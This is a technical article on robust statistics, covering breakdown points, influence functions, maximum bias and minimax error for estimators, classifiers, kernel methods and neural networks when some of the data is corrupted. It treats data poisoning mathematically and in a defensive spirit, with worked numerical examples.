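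Consider a line through the origin with slope b. The sum to minimise is

Σ |yᵢ − bxᵢ| = Σ |xᵢ| · |yᵢ/xᵢ − b|,

so each point votes for its own slope yᵢ/xᵢ with a weight of |xᵢ|. The minimiser is the weighted median of these slopes, a reduction that González Cázares and Jaramillo Gil (2026), in *Robust scale estimation in additive noise via weighted order statistics*, also use for estimating the size of noise. Suppose that 99 clean points follow a slope of 2 and that their inputs lie between 0 and 10 and add up to 495. The attacker adds one point at x = 500 with y = −5,000. It holds more than half of the total weight, and the fitted slope is exactly −10.

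Huber's loss does no better, because it caps the error at each point but not the input that multiplies it. The fitted slope must satisfy Σ xᵢψ(rᵢ) = 0, where rᵢ is the error at point i and ψ(rᵢ) is that error capped at c. The clean points contribute at most 495c to the sum. To balance them, the bad point's capped error can be at most 495c/500 = 0.99c, so the line passes within 0.99c of the false label at x = 500.

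Statisticians call a point whose input lies far from the others a leverage point. According to Lecué and Lerasle, the earlier literature left the general problem of corrupted inputs unsolved and advised analysts to clean the inputs before fitting. If the attacker can change only the labels, least absolute deviations has a breakdown point above zero but below one half. With inputs of 1, 2, …, 100, the 30 largest hold 2,565 of the total weight of 5,050, which is more than half, so false labels on those 30 points are enough to break the fit.

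#### Theil–Sen

The Theil–Sen estimator computes the slope between every pair of points and takes the median of all these slopes. A pair is clean only if both of its points are, so when a fraction ε of the points is bad, a share of about (1 − ε)² of the pairs is clean. The median holds while this share exceeds one half:

(1 − ε)² > 1/2, or ε < 1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.293.

With 100 points there are 4,950 pairs. If 29 points are bad, 2,485 pairs remain clean, just over half. If 30 are bad, only 2,415 pairs remain clean, and the estimator fails. The attacker can cause this without changing any inputs, by giving the 30 points with the largest inputs false labels that form a very steep line. The Hodges–Lehmann estimator of a centre, which takes the median of the averages of all pairs, has the same 29.3% limit for the same reason. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators*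 (2019) works out the exact limit for finite samples.

#### Least trimmed squares

Least trimmed squares has a breakdown point close to one half, even with leverage points. It chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of the h smallest squared errors, where h is a little over half the number of points, and ignores the other points.

To see why the estimator resists corruption, suppose that k points are bad and that k ≤ n − h. At least h points are then clean, so a sensible fit to the clean data achieves some finite sum M that the attacker cannot raise. The estimator chooses the fit with the smallest sum, so that sum is at most M. At least h − k of the h points used by any fit are clean. If the clean inputs are in general position (no p of them lie in a common plane through the origin), an extreme fit with p coefficients can pass near at most p − 1 clean points and will be far from all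 the others. When h − k ≥ p, an extreme fit therefore has a sum above M and is not chosen. The estimator withstands any k up to the smaller of n − h and h − p. For n = 100 and p = 2, choosing h = 51 gives 49, so it takes 50 bad points to break the fit. With p = 20, the best choice is h = 60, and 41 bad points are enough.

Finding the exact minimum would require trying every set of h points, so in practice an algorithm searches for it:

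1. Pick p points at random and fit the coefficients to them exactly.
2. Compute the errors of all n points under this fit and keep the h points with the smallest squared errors.
3. Run ordinary least squares on those h points.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set of points stops changing.
5. Start again from many other random picks, and keep the fit with the smallest sum.

Neither step 2 nor step 3 can increase the sum, and there are only finitely many sets, so each run stops, but it may not reach the smallest possible sum. For example, the data might be five clean points with inputs 1 to 5 and labels 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, plus two bad points, both at x = 20 and y = −20. We fit a line through the origin with h = 4. Starting from a bad point gives a slope of −1. The run then keeps the two bad points and the clean ones at x = 1 and x = 2, refits to a slope of −0.98 and stops with a sum of about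 45. Starting from a clean point gives a slope of 2 and a sum of zero.

The number of starts therefore matters. A random pick of p points is entirely clean with probability (1 − ε)ᵖ. At ε = 0.3, a 99% chance of at least one clean pick requires seven starts when p = 2, almost 5,800 when p = 20 and about 250 million when p = 50. Even a clean pick does not guarantee the best fit. The breakdown point near one half applies to the exact minimiser, and with many coefficients an analyst should not assume that the software finds it.

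#### Rare features

Davies and Gather prove a further limit for regression estimators with the following property: if a linear function of the inputs is added to the labels, the fit shifts by that same function. If Δ is the largest share of the data whose inputs lie on a common plane through the origin, no such estimator has a breakdown point above (1 − Δ)/2. Suppose one column records whether a customer has a certain contract, and only 20% do. The other 80% of rows have a zero there and contain no information about the column's coefficient, so Δ is at least 0.8 and the limit is at most 10%. An attacker needs to corrupt only half of the rows for customers with the contract. No such method, including least trimmed squares, can have a high breakdown point on a data set with many rare features.

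### Why classifiers need another definition

A linear classifier computes b + β·x and predicts one label if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. If we apply the regression definition to β, we can find a breakdown where there is none or miss a real one. Doubling b and β changes no prediction, so even enormous coefficients can be harmless. Regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients that most classifiers include, keeps the coefficients small even when the classifier is useless.

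The guarantee has a short proof. Most classifiers minimise an average loss plus λ‖β‖², where the loss is a function of the margin y(b + β·x), which is positive for a correct prediction. Setting b and β to zero gives every example a margin of zero, so the minimum cannot exceed the loss at zero, and neither can the penalty at that minimum. For the support vector machine (SVM), whose hinge loss is 1 at zero, this means ‖β‖ ≤ √(1/λ) on any training set. With λ = 1/200 the bound is 14.1. Davies and Gather describe a regularised form of logistic regression whose coefficients stay bounded until fewer than p + 1 clean examples are left, where p is the number of inputs. With 1,000 examples and ten inputs, its formal breakdown point is 99%, although an attacker who flipped 90% of the labels would make it predict the wrong labels with high confidence.

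Zhao, Yu and Liu (2018), in *Assessing robustness of classification using an angular breakdown point*, show that one corrupted example can be enough to ruin a classifier. They drew 100 examples from each of two classes centred at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), for which the best possible error is about 16%. They then replaced one positive example with a point near (−240, 0), still labelled positive. The errors of AdaBoost, logistic regression and the SVM rose to about 45%, barely better than guessing, while the coefficients stayed bounded. A more general definition, under which an estimator fails once the clean data no longer affect it, also misses this failure, because the clean examples still influence the boundary.

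#### Counting exploding parameters

Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda (2014), in *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine*, nevertheless obtained an exact result with the norm-based definition. Their classifier applies least trimmed squares to the SVM. It drops the share μ of examples with the worst margins and fits the rest, and a second parameter ν controls how many examples help determine the boundary. The required margin is a variable in this version, so the one-line argument about the penalty does not apply and the parameters can grow without limit. Kanamori and colleagues prove that the breakdown point equals μ if μ and ν satisfy simple inequalities, and is lower otherwise. (They count the largest share that the classifier withstands, which differs from the usual definition by one example.) A practitioner can use the inequalities to rule out settings before tuning. However, the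 result guarantees only finite parameters, and the experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows that a classifier with finite parameters can still make worthless predictions. As with least trimmed squares, the algorithm may also stop at a solution that is not the best one.

#### Measuring the angle

Zhao and colleagues count a classifier as broken when corruption turns its coefficient vector β by 90 degrees or more from the true vector β₀, or from the one fitted to the clean sample. By this definition, one example out of n breaks every linear classifier whose loss grows without limit as the margin becomes more negative, including the SVM, logistic regression and AdaBoost. The attacker places a single positive example at −tβ₀, where t is very large. Any β within 90 degrees of β₀ then has a margin of about −tβ·β₀ on that example, and its loss there grows with t until it outweighs the loss on all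 the clean data, so the β that minimises the total loss must lie at least 90 degrees from β₀.

With a bounded loss, one example can add only a limited amount to the objective. Let C be the largest value of the loss, and let g be the gap in the clean objective between the best classifier on the wrong side of the 90-degree line and the best one overall. Breaking the classifier then takes at least ng/(4C) examples out of n. For C = 1 and a gap of 0.2, that is 50 examples out of 1,000. The guarantee covers the exact minimiser, and bounded losses are hard to minimise exactly. Zhao and colleagues leave open what happens with the approximate solutions that software returns.

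Limiting the inputs also protects a classifier. Kernel classifiers compare inputs through a similarity function K, which amounts to running a linear classifier on transformed inputs. If K is bounded, as the Gaussian kernel is, no example can have unlimited leverage, and the number of examples needed to break the classifier grows with n even for the hinge loss. The guarantee is weaker, at 4 examples out of 1,000 with the same gap, λ = 1/200 and an intercept of at most 1. Range checks on the inputs should also help any linear classifier, since the one-example attack requires a point arbitrarily far away.

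The angle has its own drawback because it depends on the units of the inputs. Werner (2022), in *Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems*, gives an example from ranking, where the learner only has to put cases in the right order. The true coefficients are (0.1, 2) and the fitted ones are (0.2, −1). They are more than 90 degrees apart, yet both put the cases (5, 0.2), (6, 0.3) and (1, 0.1) in the same order. For ranking, Werner instead measures how much corruption is needed to reverse the sign of every non-zero coefficient, a change that can reverse the ranking.

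#### Setting a threshold

Chen, Gao and Ren (2017), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, replace infinity in the definition of the breakdown point with a number δ that the analyst chooses. Their δ-breakdown point is the smallest contamination fraction ε at which some contamination shifts the result by more than δ with a fixed positive probability. They needed this definition because some losses are bounded, such as the distance between two sets of principal directions. A classifier's error rate is also bounded. They also show that an estimator whose error stays within δ under Huber contamination at ε has a δ-breakdown point of at least ε, so any proven error bound of this kind gives a lower bound on the δ-breakdown point.

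The breakdown point of an ordinary estimate also depends on the error threshold. The median of normally distributed readings with a spread of 1.3 degrees has a classical breakdown point of 50%. But if an error of more than 1 degree makes the answer useless, the median breaks down once 36% of the readings are false and all high. If the threshold is half a degree, it breaks down at 23%.

Lecué and Lerasle set a stricter threshold, the error that the best learner would achieve on clean, normally distributed data. For estimating d coefficients with noise variance σ², their median-of-means learner stays within a constant factor of that error with up to about σ²d outliers. With σ² = 1 and d = 50, this is about 50 bad rows, whether the data set has ten thousand rows or a million. The number stays the same because the threshold error falls as clean data are added.

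| Definition | What counts as failure | Result for an ordinary linear SVM | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-based | Coefficients grow without limit | Never fails | Misses classifiers that guess at random |
| Angular | Coefficients turn by 90 degrees or more | One example, if inputs have no limit | Depends on the units of the inputs |
| Threshold | Result shifts by more than δ | Depends on δ | The analyst must choose δ and defend it |

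The threshold version is the most useful of the three for choosing a learner, because the threshold can match what the task requires, such as losing no more than 1% of legitimate mail. It is also the hardest to calculate.

### Neural networks

The theorems above cover linear and kernel classifiers and do not extend easily to neural networks. Reordering a network's hidden units changes its parameter vector but none of its predictions, so the angle between two parameter vectors is a poor measure of how differently two networks predict. The proofs also apply only to exact minimisers, which network training does not find. There appears to be no established breakdown point for a network trained in the usual way.

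The limit of one half that Kearns and Li found for labelled examples also holds for networks. If a learner could find the network with the fewest training mistakes, that network's error rate on the clean training examples would be at most ε/(1 − ε) above the best possible, or 5.3 percentage points at ε = 0.05. This is because the network that is best on the clean examples makes at most εn further mistakes on the bad ones, and the chosen network makes no more mistakes in total. Lecué and Lerasle use a similar argument for any set of classifiers, and point out that the search is computationally infeasible, which is why practitioners minimise unbounded losses instead. The bound is also uninformative for a network large enough to memorise its training data, including the false labels, because such a network makes no training mistakes and the argument doesn't limit its error on new inputs.

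The results on linear classifiers do apply to a final linear layer trained on the outputs of a fixed pretrained network. If the attacker can make those outputs arbitrarily large, one training example is enough to break an ordinary logistic or SVM layer. Scaling every output vector to the same length prevents that attack, and the bound for bounded kernels then applies.

### Pipelines

Few systems apply a single estimator to raw data, so the analyst also needs the breakdown point of the whole chain. If one stage summarises groups and the next combines the summaries, their breakdown points multiply. Suppose 40 hospitals each report the median of 25 measurements, and an agency takes the median of the 40 reports. An attacker must corrupt 13 measurements to control one hospital's median and must control 20 hospitals to control the agency's, so 260 of the 1,000 measurements are enough, or about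 one quarter. To control a single median of all the measurements, the attacker would have to corrupt 500. A third level of grouping lowers the limit to about one eighth. The same rule applies to median-of-means. With blocks of 20 values, the mean of a block has a breakdown point of 1/20 and the median has one of 1/2, which gives 1/40 overall.

The product is the breakdown point only if the attacker can concentrate the bad data in chosen groups. If the system assigns measurements to groups at random after the corruption, each group receives about the same share of bad data, and the median of medians holds until nearly half the data is bad. An attacker who can choose which hospitals to compromise can still concentrate the bad data when each hospital is a group.

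When several stages each process the whole data set, the weakest usually determines the breakdown point. For example, dividing every column by its standard deviation before a robust regression lets one enormous value shrink all the others in its column to almost nothing. Robust scaling avoids this. A stage that copies each record into several examples divides the breakdown point by the number of copies. If one bad value spoils eight examples, as with the seven-value forecaster, least trimmed squares can withstand about 6% bad values instead of 50%.

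Damage multiplies in a similar way when the attacker corrupts single cells of a table instead of whole rows. With 100 columns and 1% of the cells corrupted at random, 63% of the rows contain at least one bad cell, more than any row-based method can withstand. Werner (2022), in *Trimming Stability Selection increases variable selection robustness*, studies this for methods that select the relevant columns, and counts such a method as broken when it selects no relevant columns. Overwriting the whole label column is always enough to break the method, and in a table with 100 input columns, the labels are 1 cell in 101.

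Werner's remedy fits a model to each of many random subsamples, discards the models with the largest errors on their own subsample, and combines the rest. Some subsamples contain a smaller share of bad rows than the full data, so the combination can withstand an overall share above one half even though each individual fit cannot. Werner presents the discarding rule as a heuristic and simulated it with outliers that fit badly. An attacker could instead supply bad rows that agree closely with one another, and the models fitted to them would have small errors and be kept.

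## Measuring the damage below the breakdown point

A learner can have a breakdown point above the chosen ε and still give a badly wrong answer at that level of corruption. The maximum bias curve gives the largest possible error at each ε. The influence function is usually easier to calculate, so analysts often have to use it instead, and they need to know when that is safe.

### The influence function

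Take the clean distribution P and mix in a fraction ε of data that all lie at a single point x. Write Δₓ for the distribution that always produces x. The influence function of an estimator T is the limit, as ε goes to zero, of

IF(x; T, P) = [T((1 − ε)P + εΔₓ) − T(P)] / ε.

*The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) treats the influence curve as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. Multiplying the curve's value at x by a small fraction ε approximates how far the estimate shifts when that fraction of the data is placed at x. If the influence at x is 3, placing 1% of the data there moves the estimate by about 0.03.

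For the mean, the contaminated value is (1 − ε)μ + εx. Subtracting μ and dividing by ε leaves x − μ, which grows without limit as x moves away from μ.

For the median, suppose that x lies above it. Half of the mixture must lie below the new median m, and only clean data lie there, so

(1 − ε)F(m) = 1/2,

where F(m) is the share of clean data below m. For small ε this gives F(m) ≈ 1/2 + ε/2, which means that the median has to move past an extra ε/2 of the clean data. If the clean data have density f at the median, that takes a step of ε/(2f). The influence is therefore 1/(2f) for any x above the median and −1/(2f) for any x below it, however far away x is. The standard normal distribution, with centre 0 and spread 1, has a density of 0.399 at its centre, so the influence is ±1.25.

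Huber's estimator settles at the value t where the pulls of all the points balance. The pull of a point at distance r is ψ(r), which equals r up to the cap c and stays at ±c beyond it. With a fraction ε of the data at x, the balance is

(1 − ε) · E[ψ(X − t)] + εψ(x − t) = 0,

where E averages over the clean data, centred at zero. Raising t slightly changes the pull of every clean point within the cap by the same amount and leaves the capped pulls as they were. The clean average is therefore about −βt, where β is the share of clean data within c of the centre. Solving for t gives an influence of ψ(x)/β. For the common choice c = 1.345 and normal data, β is 0.821, and the influence levels off at 1.345/0.821, or 1.64.

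The gross-error sensitivity is the largest absolute value of the influence function over all x. At the standard normal, it is infinite for the mean, 1.25 for the median and 1.64 for this version of Huber's estimator. Lowering c brings the sensitivity of Huber's estimator closer to 1.25, because the estimator approaches the median as c approaches zero. Rousseeuw (2019), in *Robust Statistics*, recommends estimators whose sensitivity is fairly small, not merely finite. The influence function also determines precision on clean data, since the average of its square is the variance of the estimate times the sample size. For the median, this average is 1.25², or about 1.57, which gives the 57% penalty in sensors from the opening example.

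Tukey's sensitivity curve adapts the influence function to a real sample. It adds one point to the data and multiplies the resulting change in the estimate by the new sample size. If an eleventh sensor joins the ten and reports 1,000 degrees, the mean rises by 89.1, and 11 × 89.1 is 980, the distance between the new reading and the old mean. The median rises from 19.95 to 20.0, and 11 × 0.05 is 0.55. The normal formula would predict 1.25 × 1.3, or 1.63, for the median, but the value is lower because the two middle readings happen to be only 0.1 degrees apart. Rousseeuw notes that the sensitivity curve depends strongly on the data set, whereas the influence function is defined for an estimator and a distribution.

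### The maximum bias curve

The maximum bias at fraction ε is

B(ε) = sup |T((1 − ε)P + εQ) − T(P)|,

where Q ranges over every distribution the attacker could choose. Plotted against ε, the curve contains the other two measures. As Rousseeuw's graph of it shows, its slope at zero is the gross-error sensitivity, and it rises to infinity at the breakdown point.

The median's curve takes one line to derive. Only the number of false values on each side matters, so the attacker does most harm by putting all of them on the same side. The median then moves to the point b where (1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, where Φ(b) is the share of a standard normal distribution below b. Hence

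B(ε) = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))).

*Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (2025) credits Huber's 1964 paper with showing that no translation-equivariant estimator of a centre has a smaller maximum bias than the median. The table compares the median with Huber's estimator at c = 1.345 and with the mean after trimming 8.9% of the data from each end. All values are in units of the clean data's spread. The linear approximation is ε times the gross-error sensitivity.

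| ε | Median, linear | Median, maximum bias | Huber and trimmed mean, linear | Huber, maximum bias | Trimmed mean, maximum bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.18 | Unlimited |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.42 | Unlimited |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 1.25 | Unlimited |

For the median, the linear approximation is close at ε = 0.1 but gives only about half of the true figure at 0.4. According to a rule of thumb in *Robust Statistics* by Hampel and colleagues, repeated in the *Short course on robust statistics*, the approximation is quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable up to half of it. For the median, those limits are ε = 0.125 and ε = 0.25, where the approximation is 13% and 27% too low. An analyst who relies on the rule for the median will therefore underestimate the damage an attacker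 can do.

The trimmed mean shows a worse failure. Its influence function is identical to that of Huber's estimator, so influence alone cannot distinguish the two. At ε = 0.05 their maximum biases also agree to two decimal places. At ε = 0.1 there are more false values than the trimming removes, so the attacker can move the trimmed mean any distance, while Huber's estimator shifts by 0.18. Rousseeuw makes the same comparison with 25% trimming. (He gives the matching cap as 1.349, but by the formulas above that is the gross-error sensitivity the two estimators share, and the matching cap is 0.674.) The influence function is therefore safe to use only alongside the breakdown point.

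Both measures also assume that the attacker adds false data without choosing which clean data disappear. Under strong contamination, the attacker can replace the lowest values with high ones, and the median's curve becomes Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε), which is 0.25, 0.52 and 1.28 at ε of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Its slope at zero is 2.5, exactly twice the gross-error sensitivity, because each replacement removes a downward pull and adds an upward one. The slope doubles in the same way for any estimator whose largest upward and downward influences are equal.

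You can also use the curve in reverse, to find how much corruption a task can tolerate. In the last section, the median of the temperature readings broke down at 36% corruption for a threshold of one degree, which is where its curve crosses one degree. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (2026) develops this idea for finite samples and obtains Donoho and Huber's breakdown point as a special case.

### Same breakdown point, different bias

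Huber's estimator has a breakdown point of 50% whatever its cap c, but Rousseeuw points out that its maximum bias grows with c. When c is large, almost no clean point reaches the cap, and balancing the pulls gives a bias of about cε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.1 and c = 10, the bias is 1.11 spreads, or 1.4 degrees for the sensors. With c = 100, it is over 14 degrees. The median's maximum bias at the same ε is 0.18 degrees.

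In these examples, the spread of the clean data is known. In practice, the analyst has to estimate it from the same corrupted sample, and a poor estimate can undo the protection. When one of the ten sensors falsely reports 1,000, the standard deviation rises to about 310, so a cap of 1.345 standard deviations is 417 degrees. Balancing the false reading's capped pull of 417 against the nine correct readings, which average 20, puts Huber's estimate at 66 degrees. If the analyst instead uses the median distance of the readings from their median, multiplied by 1.48 to match the standard deviation of normal data, the cap is 2.4 degrees and the estimate is 20.3.

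Finding the worst case can take more than trying enormous values. In Tukey's bisquare, a redescending estimator, a point's pull on the estimate falls to zero at a distance c from the centre. With the usual c of 4.68 spreads, a small amount of contamination does the most harm at about 2.1 spreads, where the influence is 1.77, and does no harm beyond 4.68. For the sensors, the most damaging false reading is about 22.7 degrees, which looks plausible, while a reading of 1,000 has no effect. An attacker who knows the estimator would choose 22.7, and a test that tries only absurd values would miss the damage.

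*A Parametric Framework for the Comparison of Methods of Very Robust Regression* (2014) compares several regression estimators that all have an asymptotic breakdown point of 50%. Its simulations move a tight cluster of outliers around the regression line, and the bias is appreciable only when the cluster is at an intermediate distance. According to *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst, 2008), projection estimators for regression combine a low maximum bias with a high breakdown point and bounded influence, but are difficult to compute.

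### Bounded influence in kernel methods

For kernel methods, a designer can often tell whether the influence function is bounded from the loss and the kernel alone. These methods choose the function f that minimises the average loss plus a penalty λ‖f‖². Christmann and Steinwart (2007), in *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization*, derive the influence function for convex losses that are twice differentiable. Apart from a constant, it is

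−L′(y, f(x)) · S⁻¹u(x),

where (x, y) is the added example, L′ is the slope of the loss with respect to the prediction, u(x) is the input after the kernel's transformation, and S is the curvature of the whole objective. This has the same form as the result for Huber's estimator, with the pull of the new point divided by the resistance of the clean data.

Only L′ and u(x) depend on the added example. A bounded kernel, such as the Gaussian, keeps u(x) bounded. If labels can take any value, the influence is then bounded exactly when the slope of the loss is. Logistic loss meets this condition, but squared loss does not because its slope grows with the error. A linear kernel is unbounded, so extreme inputs can have unbounded influence even when the slope of the loss is bounded, as with the single example that ruined a linear SVM. *Quantitative Robustness of Localized Support Vector Machines*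 (2019) lists the conditions for a version of the SVM that fits separate models in different regions, and notes that one can verify them without knowing anything about the data's distribution.

Christmann and Steinwart also bound the damage at any ε, so their result limits the maximum bias as well as the influence. It covers convex losses that depend only on the error y − f(x), and these may have kinks, as Huber's loss does in its second derivative. For a Gaussian kernel and a loss whose slope never exceeds 1, no prediction can shift by more than

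2ε/λ.

With ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.05, the bound is 0.4 in the units of the label. But λ must shrink as the dataset grows for the learner to converge to the best predictor. The schedule λ = n^(−0.4), for example, satisfies Christmann and Steinwart's condition for these losses. Under this schedule, with ε still at 0.01, the bound is 0.8 for n = 10,000 examples and 5.0 for n = 1,000,000. The guarantee therefore weakens as the dataset grows, though the true damage may be much smaller than the bound.

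A small experiment by Christmann and Steinwart shows where bounded influence stops helping. They generated 101 points along a straight line, with inputs from −5 to 5, and then moved one label to 100. This strongly affected a regression with squared loss, but had much less effect on one whose loss grows linearly for large errors. Adding up to three points at x = 100 with a label of 0 had a large effect on the fit with a linear kernel and little effect with a Gaussian kernel. In regions with little or no clean data, however, a single added point can greatly change the predictions even with a Gaussian kernel, a weakness that backdoor triggers exploit. Christmann and Steinwart see no general hope of making such predictions robust.

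In classification the labels can only be −1 or +1, so the attacker can't add an extreme label. If the kernel is bounded, the clean classifier's outputs are too, so even squared loss has a bounded slope at any example the attacker could add. *On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition* (Christmann and Steinwart, 2004) gives conditions for bounded influence in classification and treats kernel logistic regression, SVMs, least squares and the AdaBoost loss as special cases. A bounded influence can still be large. If the attacker adds an example that the clean classifier gets wrong with a margin of −5, the slope there is 0.99 for the logistic loss and 1 for the SVM's hinge loss, but e⁵, or about 148, for AdaBoost's exponential loss.

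The hinge loss has a kink, where the ordinary derivative does not exist. *Support Vector Machines for Additive Models* (2010) uses a weaker kind of derivative, which may vary with direction, to obtain results for non-smooth losses. With a bounded, continuous kernel and a loss of limited slope, the resulting influence function is again bounded under some further conditions.

### Small changes to every data point

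All of these measures assume that most of the data remain untouched. Lai and Bayraktar, in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Robust Estimators*, consider an attacker who sees the whole data set and can alter every point, but only slightly. The attacker might, for example, tamper with the calibration that all ten temperature sensors share. The budget limits the size of the changes δ₁, …, δₙ:

(1/n) · [|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ] ≤ ηᵖ.

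With p = 2, η is the root-mean-square change per point. The adversarial influence function is the limit, as η goes to zero, of the largest shift the attacker can cause divided by η. Letting p go to zero instead gives the usual budget, which limits how many points the attacker can alter but not how far each can move.

For estimators that balance pulls, such as the mean and Huber's estimator, the adversarial influence function at p = 2 is

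√(average of ψ′²) / |average of ψ′|,

where ψ′ is the slope of the pull at each data point. This ratio is never below 1, and it equals 1 only if every point has the same slope. The mean has that property, so by this measure it is the most robust estimator of its kind. Huber's estimator has a slope of 1 for the share β of points within the cap and 0 for the rest, which gives 1/√β. With β = 0.821 that is 1.10. If the budget limits the average absolute change instead (p = 1), the figure is 1/β, or 1.22.

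Small corruptions can move a robust estimator further than the plain mean, because the robust estimator ignores small changes to some of the data and an attacker can use the whole budget on the rest. Suppose the analyst drops the lowest and highest of the ten sensor readings and averages the other eight. Against the plain mean, the attacker does best by raising all ten readings by η, which raises the mean by η. Against the trimmed mean, the attacker leaves the two extreme readings alone and raises the other eight by η√(10/8), which raises the estimate by about 1.12η.

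The median is much more exposed than the mean, because an attacker can move it by changing only values near the middle. To raise it from 0 to t in a large standard normal sample, the attacker raises every value between 0 and t to t. For small t, the mean squared change is about 0.399t³/3. With η = 0.01, the median can move by 0.09, nine times the 0.01 that the mean can move. Under Huber contamination, however, no estimator of a centre has a smaller maximum bias than the median.

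Lai and Bayraktar therefore look for the estimator with the smallest adversarial influence among those whose gross-error sensitivity stays below a chosen limit. In the best solution, the slope of the pull declines gradually towards the tails and then stays at zero. Limiting gross-error sensitivity can raise the adversarial influence only slightly. In their example, the data come from an exponential distribution whose starting point is unknown. The mean has an adversarial influence of exactly 1, but its gross-error sensitivity is unlimited. Their formulas give an adversarial influence of about 1.01 for a limit of 3, and about 1.10 for a limit close to 1.

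The theory covers only vanishingly small changes, and this paper treats only single-number estimates. The paper still gives a practical reason to establish what the attacker can change before choosing an estimator, since a median works well when the attacker controls a few sensors but poorly when the attacker can slightly alter all of them.

### Influence estimates for deep networks

In deep learning, researchers use influence functions for a different purpose, to find the training examples responsible for a particular output. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trace this use to a 2017 paper by Koh and Liang. The ideal test would remove each example in turn, retrain the model and compare, but as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains, that takes far too much computation. The influence of a training example z on a query z′ is instead

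g(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z),

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters and H is the curvature of the average training loss. Dividing by the number of training examples approximates how much the loss on the query would rise if one removed z and retrained.

The approximation can be poor even for a simple mean. Seven correct readings that average 20 and three false ones of 1,000 have a mean of 314. Adding up the influence estimates for the three false readings predicts that removing them would lower the mean to 108, but the correct answer is 20. The estimates ignore the extra weight that each removal gives the remaining points. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) adds up a more accurate correction for each single removal, called a Newton step, and predicts 85 here. Each correction is exact for removing one reading from a mean, but the total is still too small because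 each is computed with the other two false readings still in the data. Coordinated poison would cause the same kind of error.

Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the formula assumes training has reached a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Network training usually stops earlier, and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The standard remedy alters the curvature so that the formula can be applied, but the result estimates something other than the effect of removing an example and retraining.

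That effect is hard to measure, because retraining on identical data with a different random start or data order also changes the model. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) tested this on a small network trained to predict the strength of concrete. It predicted the effects of removing single examples with a method that needs more computation because it differentiates through the training process. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was close to zero, because random variation hid the tiny differences between removals. When the results were averaged over a very large number of random seeds, the predictions matched rather well. For example, suppose that removing an example changes a prediction by 0.01 and that the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.1 across seeds. Measuring the change with a standard error of 0.005 then takes 800 models trained with the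 example and 800 trained without it.

Sindlinger and colleagues used an easier test for language models, checking only whether the examples with high scores are relevant. They trained one model on the full training text and another on the same text without any sentences that had a given property, such as a grammatical construction or a particular fact. Comparing the two models showed whether the first had learned the property from those sentences. They then checked whether three approximations of the influence formula ranked those sentences highly. The models were GPT-2 models, an early and small type of language model, trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. On average the high-scoring sentences were relevant, but they did not always have the property, and the results varied with the property, the model's size and the approximation.

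Evidence from larger models is also mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ruis and others of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents that supported a fact were among the 500 highest-scoring in only 30 to 55% of cases. In another 2025 study, by Chang and others, a standard keyword search was more reliable at finding text that stated the relevant facts than one of the three approximations.

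Sindlinger and colleagues also rescale every gradient to the same length before comparing them, so that a few examples with enormous gradients don't dominate the ranking. This makes sense for finding relevant text, but it discards the size of each example's influence, which the gross-error sensitivity is meant to limit. Such scores can help an analyst choose which training examples to inspect, but they cannot bound the damage an attacker could do.

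## Comparing an estimator with the smallest achievable error

At ε = 0.1, an attacker who adds false readings can shift the median of normally distributed data by at most 0.14 spreads. To judge whether a better estimator exists, an analyst needs to know the minimax error, which is the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can guarantee. An estimator's worst-case error is its largest error over every distribution in a chosen family of possible clean distributions, such as all normal distributions with a spread of 1, and every attack that the chosen contamination model allows.

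By this measure, an estimator that always returns 20 degrees is worthless, even though its breakdown point is 1. The family contains distributions centred anywhere, so the estimator's worst-case error is unlimited.

### Two clean distributions that look the same

Nobody can test every estimator, so a lower bound on the minimax error needs an argument that covers them all. Suppose an attacker can corrupt data from two distributions, P₁ and P₂, so that the corrupted data have the same distribution in both cases. Any estimator then behaves identically in both. If the means of P₁ and P₂ are a distance δ apart, any estimate is at least δ/2 from one of them, no matter how much data there is.

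Under Huber contamination the attacker can do this exactly when the total variation distance between P₁ and P₂ is at most ε/(1 − ε), a condition that Diakonikolas and colleagues use in their work on regression with clean inputs. To see why, take the larger of the two densities at every point and multiply it by 1 − ε. The area under the larger density is 1 plus the total variation distance. At the limit, the total is

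(1 − ε)(1 + ε/(1 − ε)) = 1,

so the result is itself a probability distribution. It never lies below (1 − ε)P₁ or (1 − ε)P₂, which means that an attacker can reach it from either one by adding data.

Two normal distributions with unit variance and means δ apart have a total variation distance of 2Φ(δ/2) − 1, where Φ(b) is again the share of a standard normal distribution below b. Setting this equal to ε/(1 − ε) gives

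δ/2 = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))),

which is the median's maximum bias. With unlimited data, then, no estimator of any kind has a smaller worst-case error than the median. (Huber's result in the last section covered only translation-equivariant estimators.) At ε = 0.1 this is 0.14 spreads, and since the sensors in the opening example have a spread of 1.3 degrees, it comes to 0.14 × 1.3, or 0.18 degrees. Clean readings centred at 19.82 degrees and at 20.18 degrees can then lead to identical data, and no method can promise a smaller error. Huber's estimator with the usual cap has a maximum bias about 1.3 times the minimum. An analyst who prefers it for its precision on clean data now knows what that costs.

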